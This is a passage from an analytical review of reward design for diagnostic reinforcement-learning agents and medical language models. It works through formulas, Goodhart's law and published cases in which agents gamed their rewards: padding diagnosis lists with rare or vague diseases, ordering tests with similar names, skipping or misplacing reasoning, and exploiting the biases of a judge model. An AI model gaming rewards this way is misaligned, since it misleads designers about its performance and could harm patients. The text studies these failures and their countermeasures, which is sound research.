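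A question that cuts the cross-entropy from 2.0 to 0.5 earns $2.0 - 0.99 \times 0.5 = 1.505$ at full weight. It earns 0.001 at turn 2, when the weight is 0.0007, and 1.44 at turn 14, when the weight is 0.958. CASANDE can wait without asking extra questions, because it asks about 20 anyway and can change their order.

The exploration reward partly offsets this reason to delay. If the reference contains one disease, those cross-entropies mean that its probability rises from 14% to 61%. If the other diseases keep their proportions, the divergence is 0.126. The question then earns the following at different turns, before the question penalty:

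| Turn | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 1.49 | 1.37 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Confirmation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 1.21 | 1.44 |
| Total | 1.49 | 1.37 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1.21 | 1.44 |

Asking this question immediately is worth almost the same as waiting until turn 14, but the discount makes asking immediately the better choice. The worst time to ask is around turn 8, when the question is worth about a sixth as much.

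The agent still earns more by delaying a less informative question. If an answer raises the probability of the right disease from 50% to 60%, the agent earns 0.06 for asking the question at turn 2 and 0.18 at turn 14. The two rewards together therefore encourage the agent to start with the questions that change its belief most and end with those that change it slightly. This is close to what the designers intended, and it is the best argument for the timetable.

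But the timetable also rewards an agent for moving away from the right diagnosis and then returning to it. If the agent in the earlier example drops from 61% to 14% on the right disease at turn 2, it earns 1.37 for exploration and loses only 0.001 for moving away from the truth. If it recovers at turn 14, it earns another 1.44. The total is 2.81, against question penalties of 1. An agent that stayed at 61% would have earned almost nothing from either term.

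With a correct model of diseases and symptoms, an agent could not rely on such detours. CASANDE's classifier may allow more of them, because its early beliefs can be as erratic as they were for the 20-year-old man with chest pain. Nobody has shown that the agent seeks out such swings, but the added reward gives it an incentive to do so.

Following Devlin and Kudenko, the designers could have removed this incentive by making the weight part of the potential:

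$$F = w_t\,\mathrm{CE}(b_t,y) - \gamma\,w_{t+1}\,\mathrm{CE}(b_{t+1},y)$$

Each belief now has the same weight when the agent arrives at it as when it leaves. An agent that waits with a cross-entropy of 2.0 loses some reward on every turn as the weight rises, for a total of 1.91 between turns 2 and 14 if the discount is ignored. Asking the question then earns it 1.43, for a net loss of 0.49. An agent that asks at turn 2 and keeps its cross-entropy at 0.5 also loses 0.49, so the timing of the question no longer matters. But the term then rewards only the quality of the final belief, which makes it useless to a designer who wants the agent to confirm late.

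### A differential of two

The list reward of Hua and colleagues has the opposite problem because it changes the best policy too little. Its expected value is the average probability of the listed diseases, so the best list under this term alone contains only the most probable disease. Their two theorems do not address this because they compare only lists that already contain the right disease, whereas an agent has to choose a list without knowing which disease is right.

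The bonus of 0.1 for discriminating tests, which presumably requires at least two candidates, can make a second disease worth naming. Let the two most likely diseases have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and let $v_2$ be the weight of second place in a list of two. The longer list is better when

$$(1-v_2)\,p_1 + v_2\,p_2 + 0.1 > p_1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p_1 - p_2 < \frac{0.1}{v_2}$$

The weight $v_2$ is 0.223 before test results and 0.339 afterwards, which gives the limits of 45 and 29 percentage points.

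A third disease is never worth adding. It brings no further bonus, and it lowers the average unless it is as likely as the others. For the chest pain patient after all four answers, the expected rewards are:

| Diseases listed | Before test results, without / with bonus | After test results, without / with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Chest wall (39%) | 0.39 / – | 0.39 / – |
| + acute coronary (28%) | 0.37 / 0.47 | 0.35 / 0.45 |
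| + respiratory (26%) | 0.36 / 0.46 | 0.34 / 0.44 |
| + oesophageal (7%) | 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.32 / 0.42 |

The best list contains chest wall syndrome and acute coronary syndrome but leaves out respiratory disease, which is almost as likely as the coronary syndrome. One answer earlier, before the patient described the pain as oppressive, the probabilities were 45% for chest wall syndrome, 25% for respiratory disease and 24% for acute coronary syndrome. The best list at that point left out acute coronary syndrome, which is a heart attack or something close to it.

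The differences between lists of two, three and four are only about 0.01 per disease before test results, so training might not push the agent very hard towards the shorter ones. Still, of these two rewards, only the bonus favours listing more than one disease, and it favours listing no more than two.

A different formula would better suit the aim of a broad early differential. Suppose the agent earned 1 if the right disease was anywhere on its list and lost 0.1 for each disease it named. Its best list would then contain every disease with a probability above 10%, in any order. At either point in the interview, that list would be chest wall syndrome, acute coronary syndrome and respiratory disease. A designer who worried about missing a dangerous disease could reduce the penalty for listing it. With a penalty of 0.02, the agent would have listed acute coronary syndrome from the start, when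 its probability was only 5%.

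## Proxies, specification gaming and the gap between them

CASANDE's reward formula lets an agent gain reward from some swings in belief, but this doesn't show that an agent will learn to produce them. Researchers have different terms for a reward that allows this and an agent that learns to do it, and a third for what can happen as training continues, though they don't all use these terms in the same way.

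### One reward, four terms

CASANDE receives a reward of 2 for every symptom or risk factor it finds in the patient. Its designers want questions that lead to a good diagnosis. Individual questions are hard to score this way, but positive findings are easy to count. The count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers reward in place of what they want.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) counts a measure as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions encountered under an ordinary policy, called the base policy. The symptom count would qualify if, in ordinary interviews, the questions that uncover symptoms also tend to be the ones that help.

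A reward is misspecified if it gets the designer's preferences in the wrong order, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, state a similar condition for policies. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $\tilde J(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

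$$\tilde J(\pi) < \tilde J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi) > J(\pi')$$

Suppose one agent asks questions that separate similar diseases, finds three symptoms and diagnoses correctly 80% of the time. Another asks about symptoms that usually accompany the first complaint, finds six and diagnoses correctly 65% of the time. A reward that counts symptoms found is misspecified because it ranks the second agent higher despite its lower accuracy. Designers can find this flaw without training an agent on the reward.

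Almost every proxy fails this test. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a proxy avoids reversals only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The argument is easiest for an agent that can choose between policies at random before each patient. Suppose both rewards give the best policy 1 and the worst 0, while a third policy gets 0.5 under the true reward and 0.75 under the proxy. An agent that follows the best policy with probability 0.625, and the worst otherwise, averages 0.625 under both rewards. This agent does better than the third policy under the true reward but worse under the proxy. Some probability will produce such a reversal whenever the two rewards give the third policy different values, however small the difference.

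An imperfect proxy can be safe when an agent has only a few policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for only two of them never ranks a worse result above a better one, but rewarding it for only one does, because cleaning that room then scores higher than cleaning the other two. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

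An agent engages in specification gaming when it earns the reward as written but misses its purpose. An agent trained on the symptom count would be gaming if it learned to collect easy "yes" answers about a child's runny nose and skip the question about fever that might have pointed to pneumonia. Many papers call this reward hacking, but Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, reserves the term for exploits aimed at the reward or the measuring mechanism, such as editing the program that grades the work.

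Laidlaw and colleagues add a threshold, counting a case as reward hacking only if the policy trained on the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, for example, a proxy that favoured cheap insulin produced a policy with a true return of about −599,000, against −73,000 for the base policy. CASANDE does not meet this threshold for reward hacking if the base policy is the same agent without shaping and the true reward is the F1 score. The F1 score was slightly higher with shaping, but it is itself a proxy.

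Some exploits come from the environment rather than the reward formula. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, which designers have to rewrite, from loosely constrained environments, which they have to repair, and notes that the boundary is fuzzy. In *MedAction*, where only documented tests have results, an agent could learn that if an unusual antibody test has a result, the original doctors suspected the matching disease. Supplying plausible results for undocumented tests would probably reduce this exploit more than rewriting the reward would.

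Over-optimisation describes the course of training. The true return rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls, while the return under the proxy keeps rising. If $\lambda$ measures how hard the training pushes on the proxy, from 0 to 1, the loss is

$$\max_\lambda J(\pi_\lambda) - J(\pi_1)$$

An agent trained on the symptom count might improve from 50% to 75% accuracy as it learns to ask relevant questions, then fall to 65% as it drops useful questions that patients usually answer "no". Detecting this drop requires measuring accuracy at several points in training, whereas gaming can be visible in a single finished agent. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found such a drop in 19.3% of their experiments. They used small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it happens in medicine.

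An over-optimised agent may have performed well earlier in training. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, optimising a suitable imperfect proxy still improves outcomes if the designer limits the agent's capabilities enough.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the familiar version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, all of which could affect a diagnostic agent. Manheim and Garrabrant had set out these mechanisms a year earlier.

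- In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the target plus some error, so picking the highest scores also picks out errors. The answers that move an agent's belief most will include informative ones and ones that its classifier misread. Noise of this kind may be why process rewards can suffer severe reward hacking during reinforcement learning, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, suggest.
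- In extremal Goodhart, the relationship holds in the usual range and fails outside it. A moderate change of belief suggests an informative answer, but a string of complete reversals suggests an unstable classifier.
- In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the target go together without one producing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may accompany quality only because informative answers tend to be long. Careful doctors may likewise write longer differentials and make fewer mistakes, but forcing an agent to write a longer list would not make it careful.
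- In adversarial Goodhart, the agent manipulates the proxy, as a language model would by writing a deliberately poor first differential. The researchers behind *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* thought their models too weak for such strategies. More recently, Thaman found that language models with access to tools exploited unintended shortcuts in 0 to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model.

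The damage a measure's errors do depends on how common large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus a random error. Goodhart's law is very weak when the errors are normally distributed. If huge errors are more common than huge values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

CASANDE's exploration reward has the advantage of using a bounded divergence, which limits the reward an agent can get from a single misreading. A reward based on the gain in log-probability has no such limit, so an agent that raises its probability for the right disease from one in a million to 1% receives 9.2, even if the first figure was a mistake.

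### From the patient's health to a divergence

Several proxies stand between CASANDE's reward and anything a patient would care about.

| Stand-in | What it replaces | How the two can come apart |
|---|---|---|
| A correct diagnosis | The patient's health | Missing a heart attack does far more harm than missing reflux, but each is one wrong diagnosis |
| The dataset's label | A correct diagnosis | A real patient can have two diseases, and each synthetic patient has one |
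| The reference differential | The label | The differential can rank the labelled disease last |
| A divergence between two beliefs | Progress towards the reference differential | Moving away from the reference earns as much as moving towards it |

The two ends of the chain may be weakly correlated even if each step looks safe enough alone. Suppose each of the four stand-ins has a correlation of 0.9 with the thing it replaces. If the errors at each step are unrelated, the correlation between the two ends is $0.9^4$, or 0.66. Correlations behave like cosines of angles, and 0.9 corresponds to about 26°. When the errors combine as badly as possible, the four angles add up to 103°, which gives a correlation of −0.23. Nobody has measured the real correlations, and the last one is probably well below 0.9. The confirmation reward avoids that last step because it depends directly on the distance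 to the reference differential.

### Where the reference differentials come from

No doctor wrote the differentials that CASANDE learns to reproduce. Fansi Tchango and colleagues describe how they generated DDXPlus:

1. They started from a knowledge base belonging to the company Dialogue Health Technologies, which draws on more than 20,000 medical papers and which several doctors reviewed. Of its 440 diseases, they used the 49 in a group associated with cough, sore throat or breathing problems.
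2. A program drew each patient's age and sex from census figures for New York State, decided whether the patient had travelled recently, and then drew a disease. The team raised disease rates below 10% to 10% and lowered those above 100% to 100%, since three common conditions would otherwise have accounted for more than half of the patients.
3. The program drew symptoms and risk factors at the frequencies in the knowledge base, mostly treating them as independent once the disease, age and sex were known.
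4. The team gave all of these findings at once to a commercial rule-based diagnosis engine built on the same knowledge base. If the engine asked anything else, the answer was "no". The engine returned a scored list of diseases.
5. The team discarded patients whose list did not contain the disease they had been given, as well as those for whom the engine reached 30 turns without an answer. They deleted diseases outside the 49, which on average held 10% of the probability, and rescaled the rest.

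CASANDE's F1 score of 94% therefore measures agreement with this engine. The engine has run on a telemedicine platform, and its developers compared its differentials with those of clinicians who had not seen the evidence it collected, but the paper gives no figure for how often the two agreed.

One published patient is a 79-year-old smoker with chronic lung disease and sudden stabbing chest pain. She has had a collapsed lung before, as have members of her family. The program assigned her another collapsed lung as her actual disease, but the engine ranks it last of seven diseases, at 6%, with unstable angina first at 26%. An agent that gave the collapsed lung 60%, and divided the rest in the engine's proportions, would earn 0.67 less in classification reward than one that copied the engine. The engine may still be right to rank a heart problem first, since one patient's actual disease doesn't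 settle what the odds were. A doctor who commented on the case called the diagnosis atypical for her demographic and wanted more questions about the heart. The team warns that the dataset is biased towards diseases with high mortality, which suits acute care.

The dataset's construction also explains some of CASANDE's results. All the systems trained to predict the differential include the true disease for at least 99% of patients, but this is less impressive because the team had removed every patient whose reference differential omitted that disease. The disease frequencies are artificial too. Ebola is one of the 49 diseases, and among patients who could catch it, it is drawn at least a tenth as often as a cold. An agent that learned its starting probabilities from this data would need new ones before it saw real patients.

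Step 4 matters most to the claim of imitating doctors' reasoning. The engine received everything at once, so DDXPlus doesn't record what a doctor, or even the engine, would have believed after three questions. The designers' formulas determine how beliefs change before the final ones, which the dataset supplies.

When the engine interviews real patients, it first asks the questions most likely to rule out the most diseases, then asks about the diseases with the highest risk of death or serious illness, and finally asks about risk factors for its five leading candidates. Its developers wanted the resulting history to be as close as possible to a clinician's. CASANDE's designers had the same aim, but they wanted the first questions to keep several diseases under consideration. The dataset can't show which approach is closer to what doctors do.

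### Breadth and movement

Fansi Tchango and colleagues say that the agent should consider several diseases early on. They take this to mean that its belief should be "constantly changing", and their exploration reward rewards that change. How much a belief changes is different from how many diseases it covers, as a few invented answers to the first question show. The third column is the exponential of the entropy, which equals the number of diseases when all are equally likely. The reward includes the multiplier of 12 and the weight of 0.98 at turn 0, but not the penalty for asking.

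| Belief before | Belief after | Effective number of diseases | Exploration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five diseases at 20% each | The same | 5 → 5 | 0 |
| Five diseases at 20% each | Two of them at 50% each | 5 → 2 | 3.2 |
| Two diseases at 50% each | Those two and three more at 20% each | 2 → 5 | 3.2 |
| 99% disease A, 1% disease B | 1% disease A, 99% disease B | 1.06 → 1.06 | 7.5 |

The reward is the same for widening the differential as for narrowing it. The agent that never seriously considers more than one disease at a time earns 92% of the maximum reward, while the agent that keeps five diseases under consideration earns nothing.

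The substitution is more reasonable than the table suggests, because an agent with correct beliefs would hardly ever produce the last row. Under Bayes' rule, the average of the possible beliefs after an answer equals the belief before it, so an agent that is rightly 99% sure of a disease can fall to 1% at most about once in 99 times. When an agent's beliefs are correct, a shift in them is therefore a fair sign that the diagnosis was still uncertain. A test that settles the diagnosis has an average divergence of 0.42 when five diseases are equally likely, but only 0.01 when there are two candidates and one already has a probability of 99%.

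The connection no longer holds when beliefs are wrong, as CASANDE's may be early in the interview. Heart attack disappeared from the 20-year-old man's list of possible diagnoses and immediately returned, which is probably an example of this.

So the exploration reward is misspecified as a measure of breadth. It is less clear whether CASANDE games it. The agent responds to the reward, since a higher exploration weight made its belief move more at the start of the interview. But it could produce these larger shifts by asking more informative questions, which would be welcome, or by finding questions that confuse its classifier. The team could tell these apart by checking how accurate the early probabilities are with and without the exploration reward. For instance, diseases given a 30% probability after three questions should be present about 30% of the time.

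The fix depends on whether the classifier is at fault. If it is, the team could train it on partial interviews, as AARLC does. The team decided against this because asking for the full reference differential after two or three answers might confuse the classifier. Using the true disease as the target for partial interviews would avoid that problem, since the best prediction would then be whatever the evidence so far supports.

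If the formula is at fault, it could be replaced with a direct reward for breadth, such as the effective number of diseases in the early turns. But an agent could earn that reward by asking irrelevant questions, since the answers would leave all five diseases possible. A doctor keeps several diseases in mind in order to test them, and neither breadth nor movement alone measures that.

### Two borderline cases

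Suppose diseases A and B are equally likely and an agent asks four useful questions. Two of the answers each multiply the odds of A by nine, and the other two do the same for B. If the answers favouring A come first, the probability of A goes from 50% to 90%, 99%, 90% and back to 50%. If they alternate, it goes from 50% to 90%, 50%, 90% and 50%. The exploration reward is 2.6 for the first order and 4.5 for the second.

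If only the diagnosis matters, preferring the alternating order is acceptable. The patient answers the same questions and the agent reaches the same belief, so both orders earn the same true reward. Skalse and colleagues do not count it as a reversal when a proxy only breaks a tie. The agent also can't choose the patient's answers, so it could at most learn which orders tend to produce swings.

The verdict changes if the order of the questions matters in itself, either because the question about a heart attack should come early or because a doctor has to follow the transcript. The reward is then misspecified, because it omits something the designer wanted. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites Wang and Huang's proof that an agent optimising a limited set of measures will put too little effort into the qualities those measures omit. The physician's low marks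 for the logical order of CASANDE's questions fit that result. The remedy would be to reward good ordering, for example with a bonus for asking about dangerous diseases early. Watching the agent for suspicious behaviour would achieve little, because each question is sensible on its own.

Suppose a patient could have any of five equally likely diseases, and the first answer settles which. The agent earns 5.0 for exploration and can earn no more of that reward, because it is already certain of the disease. Each further question carries a penalty of 0.5 and earns 2 for a "yes", so, ignoring discounting, the agent gains on average by asking whenever the chance of a "yes" is above 25%. With a dozen or so findings still to uncover, it may have many such questions.

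Continuing to question the patient is acceptable if the agent's job is to prepare a full history for a doctor, which is roughly the goal in DDXPlus. If its job is to reach a diagnosis quickly, the reward for positive findings is misspecified and the designer should lower it. The exploration term doesn't need to change in either case.

The agent would be gaming the reward if it had learned that one question usually settles the diagnosis but delayed asking it to collect exploration reward for smaller steps. The patient would then answer extra questions that only raise the agent's score. The comparison of one decisive question with four halvings showed that this incentive exists. A designer could test for the behaviour using simulated patients for whom a decisive question is available, comparing how often the agent asks it first when trained with and without the exploration reward. If the reward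 makes the agent wait, the designer would have to replace the divergence with a measure that gives the same total reward for one large step as for several small ones, since lowering the reward for positive findings would not fix the problem.

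## Gaming seen in medical agents, and the countermeasures

Medical agents have gamed their rewards in training, but little has been published about it. Designers describe most of the known cases in a sentence or two, saying what odd behavior they noticed and what they changed in response. They rarely counted how often it happened. The diagnostic cases below all come from simulated consultations, replayed case reports or examination questions, and none shows harm to a patient.

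### Long lists and vague names

During training, Hua and colleagues used a language model as a judge to decide whether the agent's list of possible diagnoses included the right disease. The agent exploited this by adding rare diseases to its list for every case, and some lists included diseases that the patient's sex ruled out. It also named broad categories, which the judge tended to accept because they fit many diseases.

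The first trick works whenever a correct entry earns full marks regardless of its position. Adding a disease with a probability of 0.1% then raises the expected reward by 0.001 without any penalty, so the model does best by filling every available place. Hua and colleagues trained one version of their model with this reward and allowed it ten diseases, and it listed 9.56 on average. Their own reward, which falls as the correct disease moves down the list, shortened the lists. The setting $\tau$ controls how steeply it falls.

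| Reward for the list | Right disease on first list | Right final diagnosis | Average length of first list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the right disease in any position | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.56 |
| By position, $\tau$ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.66 |
| By position, $\tau$ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.25 |
| By position, $\tau$ = 0.8, then 1.5 after test results | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.39 |

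These lists are much longer than the one or two diseases that would score best under the formula, probably because adding diseases barely reduces the reward. If the right disease is first of five, adding a sixth lowers the reward by about 0.001 before test results. The instructions also asked for a list that was very likely to contain the right diagnosis. The formula's incentive for short lists was apparently too weak to shape what the agent learned, which is a reason for caution about the similar calculations for CASANDE.

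To stop the two tricks, Hua and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions and added a penalty of 0.3. The judge now flags diseases that don't exist and entries that contradict the true diagnosis, such as testicular cancer when the patient has ovarian cancer. It also compares each entry with the differential in the original case report and flags it as too vague if it fits most of those diseases. One flagged entry is enough to penalize the whole list. Leaving aside the bonus for tests, a list of five with the right disease on top scores 0.71 before test results, but it scores −0.3 if the judge flags one of the other four.

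That is a strong deterrent, but it has gaps. Only 384 of the 959 training cases came with a differential to compare against, so for the other 60% the judge had to identify vague answers without one. The agent can also still add a rare disease that is unlikely but doesn't contradict anything. Hua and colleagues did not report how often either trick occurred before or after the change, or train a model without the penalty for comparison.

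One of their published examples suggests that the vagueness persisted. The trained model lists ten possible diagnoses for a 96-year-old woman with a growth on her eyelid, and eight of them begin with "metastatic". These include "metastatic tumor", which could be almost any cancer that has spread, and "metastatic lipoma", although a lipoma is a benign lump of fat. The true diagnosis, Kaposi sarcoma, is not on the list.

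More worryingly, the model then asked for molecular testing and gave two laboratory techniques as examples, without saying what to test for. The simulator that supplies test results has access to the true diagnosis. It returned a positive result for human herpesvirus 8, the virus that causes Kaposi sarcoma, and the model then made that diagnosis. The simulator had chosen the decisive test, although Hua and colleagues present the case as the model refining a vague first diagnosis into a precise one. An agent trained on such replies could learn that a vague request works as well as a precise one.

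An agent can also learn to exploit its judge's biases. Hua and colleagues guarded against this by scoring the finished model with three other language models and having a human expert check 50 cases. On the 110 English cases, the trained model's first lists contained the right disease more often than those of a larger, untrained model, by 25.2 percentage points according to Qwen2.5-Max, 18.2 according to DeepSeek-R1 and 14.6 according to GPT-5. The judge used in training was also a Qwen2.5 model, so the agent may have picked up wording that this family of models scores favorably. The evidence for this is weak, because a ten-point gap is only about a dozen cases, and the three judges agreed to within three points on the 276 Chinese cases. The human expert's figures, 68% against 52%, support a real improvement.

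### Similar tests and repeated tests

Hsu and colleagues give the most explicit report of gaming, in the technical notes to *MedAction*. Before settling on their final reward, they tried giving partial credit for near misses. A program turned each test's name into a list of numbers, so that names with related meanings got similar numbers, and the agent earned partial credit for ordering a test whose numbers were close to those of a documented one. They tried the same for diagnoses.

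Both versions failed consistently. The agent learned to order tests that resembled the documented ones but answered different medical questions. For example, a chest scan and an abdominal scan have similar names, but one cannot replace the other. With partial credit for diagnoses, the agent quickly settled on wrong diseases in the right organ system, so its reward rose but its diagnoses did not improve.

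Hsu and colleagues responded by abandoning the proxy. Their final version uses name similarity only to find candidates in the case report, and a language model then judges whether the requested test and the documented one are the same. Diagnoses are scored as either right or wrong. Abandoning the proxy seems the soundest repair in any of these cases because it removes what the agent was exploiting. However, Hsu and colleagues give no figures for the failure or the repair.

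With their final reward, the agent sometimes ordered the same test again under a different name. It is unclear what it gained. The test could have earned credit twice if the program counted names, but the repeat only wasted a turn if the program counted matched entries in the report. Hsu and colleagues penalized repetition in their reward for this reason, but they did not train a version without the penalty, so nobody knows whether it worked.

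The agent also tended to end up ordering the same common panels of tests for every patient. This may have been gaming, since common panels appear in many case reports and so often earn credit, or it may have been premature convergence, in which an agent stops trying alternatives too early. Hsu and colleagues report, again without figures, that they prevented this with a small entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its choice of actions. This bonus rewards the entropy of the policy, whereas AARLC rewards the entropy of the belief about the disease.

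The arithmetic supports their fear that an agent would keep switching diagnoses if a stricter rule credited only tests that brought it closer to the truth. Suppose an agent orders six documented tests. If it alternates between a worse diagnosis and a better one, both the stricter rule and the published rule credit three tests. If it keeps one diagnosis throughout, the stricter rule credits none and the published rule credits all six. But this is only an argument about incentives, because they did not train an agent under the stricter rule to see whether it would waver.

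Rewards are only part of the problem, because the missing results in *MedAction* also hint at what the original doctors did not suspect. When generating the training examples, the model was instructed to "treat UNAVAILABLE tests as a reason to PIVOT your diagnostic direction". This is good advice in the simulator, but in a hospital a test may be unavailable because a scanner is broken, which is no evidence against the disease it would have found. An agent that follows the instruction isn't gaming in the usual sense, since its designers told it to, but some of its accuracy may depend on a clue it would not have with real patients. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the missing results are a limitation.

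### Answers without reasoning

Some language models have to write their reasoning in one marked section and their answer in another. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) addresses two tricks that an earlier project, Med-RLVR, had reported in models trained on multiple-choice medical questions. In the first, the model skips the reasoning and gives only the answer. In the second, it writes its reasoning outside the marked section. Both tricks can earn full marks if the reward checks only the letter of the final answer.

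Tarek and Beheshti added penalties for skipped reasoning and misplaced reasoning. To detect skipped reasoning, a program compares the text in the reasoning section with stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the meanings are close enough, the model loses up to 0.5, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. To detect misplaced reasoning, the program counts the words before the reasoning section and deducts a fixed amount if there are too many.

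Two small models, each with 3 billion parameters, were trained on 1,000 questions from American medical licensing examinations, then tested on 200 more questions of the same kind and 200 health questions from a different collection. A response counts as a violation if either detector flags it.

| Model | Violations, same kind | Accuracy, same kind | Violations, different collection | Accuracy, different collection |
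|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 3% | 41% | 30% | 18% |
| Llama, trained without penalties | 11% | 41% | 32% | 20% |
| Llama, trained with penalties | 6% | 42% | 36% | 15% |
| Qwen, before training | 60% | 10% | 57% | 12% |
| Qwen, trained without penalties | 23% | 34% | 45% | 19% |
| Qwen, trained with penalties | 5% | 40% | 20% | 19% |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen. For Llama, they cut violations on familiar questions from about 22 responses to 12, but on the other collection violations rose slightly and accuracy fell. Tarek and Beheshti attribute this to the broader knowledge those questions require. That could explain the lower accuracy, but it less obviously explains why the model would write in the wrong place.

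The table also raises doubts about what the detectors measure. Qwen's violation rate was highest before any training, when it had not yet received a reward to exploit, so many of these violations must be failures to follow instructions. Only Llama shows the pattern expected from gaming, with its rate rising from 3% to 11% under the simple reward.

A breakdown suggests that nearly all the improvement was in formatting. Without the penalties, 13% of responses had too much text before the reasoning section, and with them, 2% did. Skipped reasoning, the more serious fault, fell from at most 1% to zero. Either it was rare or the detector missed it, which could easily happen if a model stated an answer without using any of the stock phrases. Because the same detectors were used for both the penalties and the test, the results don't show whether a model stopped skipping its reasoning or learned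 to phrase its answer differently.

Two other checks do little to settle this. Fifteen people preferred the responses of the model trained with penalties, but they compared it with the original Llama, not with the version trained without penalties. Two language models also scored responses for signs of gaming, but their scores did not correlate with each other.

### When good manners outweigh a dangerous mistake

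A reward that adds up scores for many qualities has a different weakness, because high scores for some can offset a disastrous score for another. In *DOCTOR-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to question simulated patients and had a language model score each of its replies in eight areas, from −5 to 5. The weights are 1 each for safety, reasoning and medical accuracy, 0.8 for information gathering, 0.7 each for completeness and faithfulness to the reference answer, and 0.5 each for empathy and humility. Dividing the weighted sum by its maximum of 31 gives a reward between −1 and 1.

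An agent would score well under this reward even if its advice were lethal, as long as the reply was kind and clear. A reply with the worst possible mark for safety and full marks for everything else has a weighted sum of 26 − 5 = 21, which gives a reward of 0.68.

Lai and colleagues prevent this with a veto. If the safety score is below zero, the reward is −1 regardless of the other scores. If reasoning or accuracy is below zero, the reward is −0.75. Unlike an ordinary penalty, a veto can't be outweighed by a large gain elsewhere. But it gives a slightly unsafe reply the same reward as a lethal one, so an agent that is already below the threshold gains nothing by becoming less dangerous.

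A version trained without the veto gave replies with a negative safety score in 1.8% of test cases, compared with 0.8% for the version with it. On 500 test cases, that is about nine unsafe replies against four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same model scored the replies and supplied the reward. On a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the score for referring emergencies was also slightly higher with the veto, at 54.4 compared with 52.7 without it.

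All of this depends on that scoring model, which has only 8 billion parameters and is the same base model from which Lai and colleagues built the agent and the simulated patient. They compared its scores with those of two physicians on 40 cases and found a rank correlation of about 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. That is weak for a model that decides which replies are safe, though Lai and colleagues read it as support for their scoring model.

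The empathy score is the most obvious target for gaming, since an agent can easily add a stock phrase of sympathy. Raising the score from 0 to 5 adds 0.08 to the reward for a turn. If the turn rewards and the diagnosis reward are simply summed, doing this for ten turns adds 0.8, nearly as much as the reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis.

It is unclear from the published results whether the agent exploited this. On a benchmark of simulated patients, it scored well above GPT-4.1 on empathy (93.8 against 75.2) but below it on clarity (69.8 against 77.8) and on staying in the role of a doctor (70.2 against 98.0). An agent that had learned to add sympathetic phrases to its replies would show roughly this pattern. But five people without medical training compared its conversations with those of four other models and ranked it first on all four of their criteria, including clarity. The rewards for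 individual replies also seem to have helped with diagnosis, since accuracy on the same benchmark fell from 60% to 52% without them. Counting repeated phrases per conversation, with and without the empathy reward, would be an easy way to check for exploitation.

### Which fixes have evidence behind them

Hsu and colleagues tried three multipliers and two caps on the credit for tests, and the cap of 0.4 led to the most accurate diagnoses. Under that cap, an agent whose tests overlap with the report by 0.8 earns no more credit for them than one with an overlap of 0.4. A multiplier of 0.5 would also reduce the first agent's credit to 0.4, but that agent would still gain from every extra match.

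Even with a cap, an agent with no idea what is wrong with the patient can earn up to 0.4 by ordering the expected tests. Gating on correctness would prevent this by giving credit for tests only if the final diagnosis is right. But the agent would then learn nothing from its good choices in cases it gets wrong, which is the problem that process rewards were meant to solve. Hsu and colleagues' gate is a compromise, since it checks the diagnosis after each test but doesn't require the final one to be correct.

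| Countermeasure | Used by | Comparison with a version that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the credit for tests | Hsu and colleagues | Compared with multipliers and a lower cap; no figures |
| Credit only if the diagnosis gets no worse | Hsu and colleagues | Yes; harmful changes of diagnosis fell from 15.2% to 4.6% of tests |
| Penalty for repeated tests | Hsu and colleagues | None |
| Entropy bonus against generic panels | Hsu and colleagues | Collapse without it; no figures |
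| Dropping credit for similar names | Hsu and colleagues | Gaming with the credit; no figures |
| Penalty for impossible or vague diagnoses | Hua and colleagues | None |
| Penalties for skipped or misplaced reasoning | Tarek and Beheshti | Yes; good results for one model, mixed for the other |
| Veto for unsafe replies | Lai and colleagues | Yes; 0.8% unsafe replies against 1.8% |

In all three comparisons with published figures, the main measure of success is the quantity that the countermeasure acts on. In *MedAction*, both the gate and the count of harmful changes use distances in a medical knowledge graph. Tarek and Beheshti reused their detectors to measure success, and Lai and colleagues reused their scoring model. These measures would not distinguish an agent that had learned to get around the countermeasure from one that had stopped gaming the reward.

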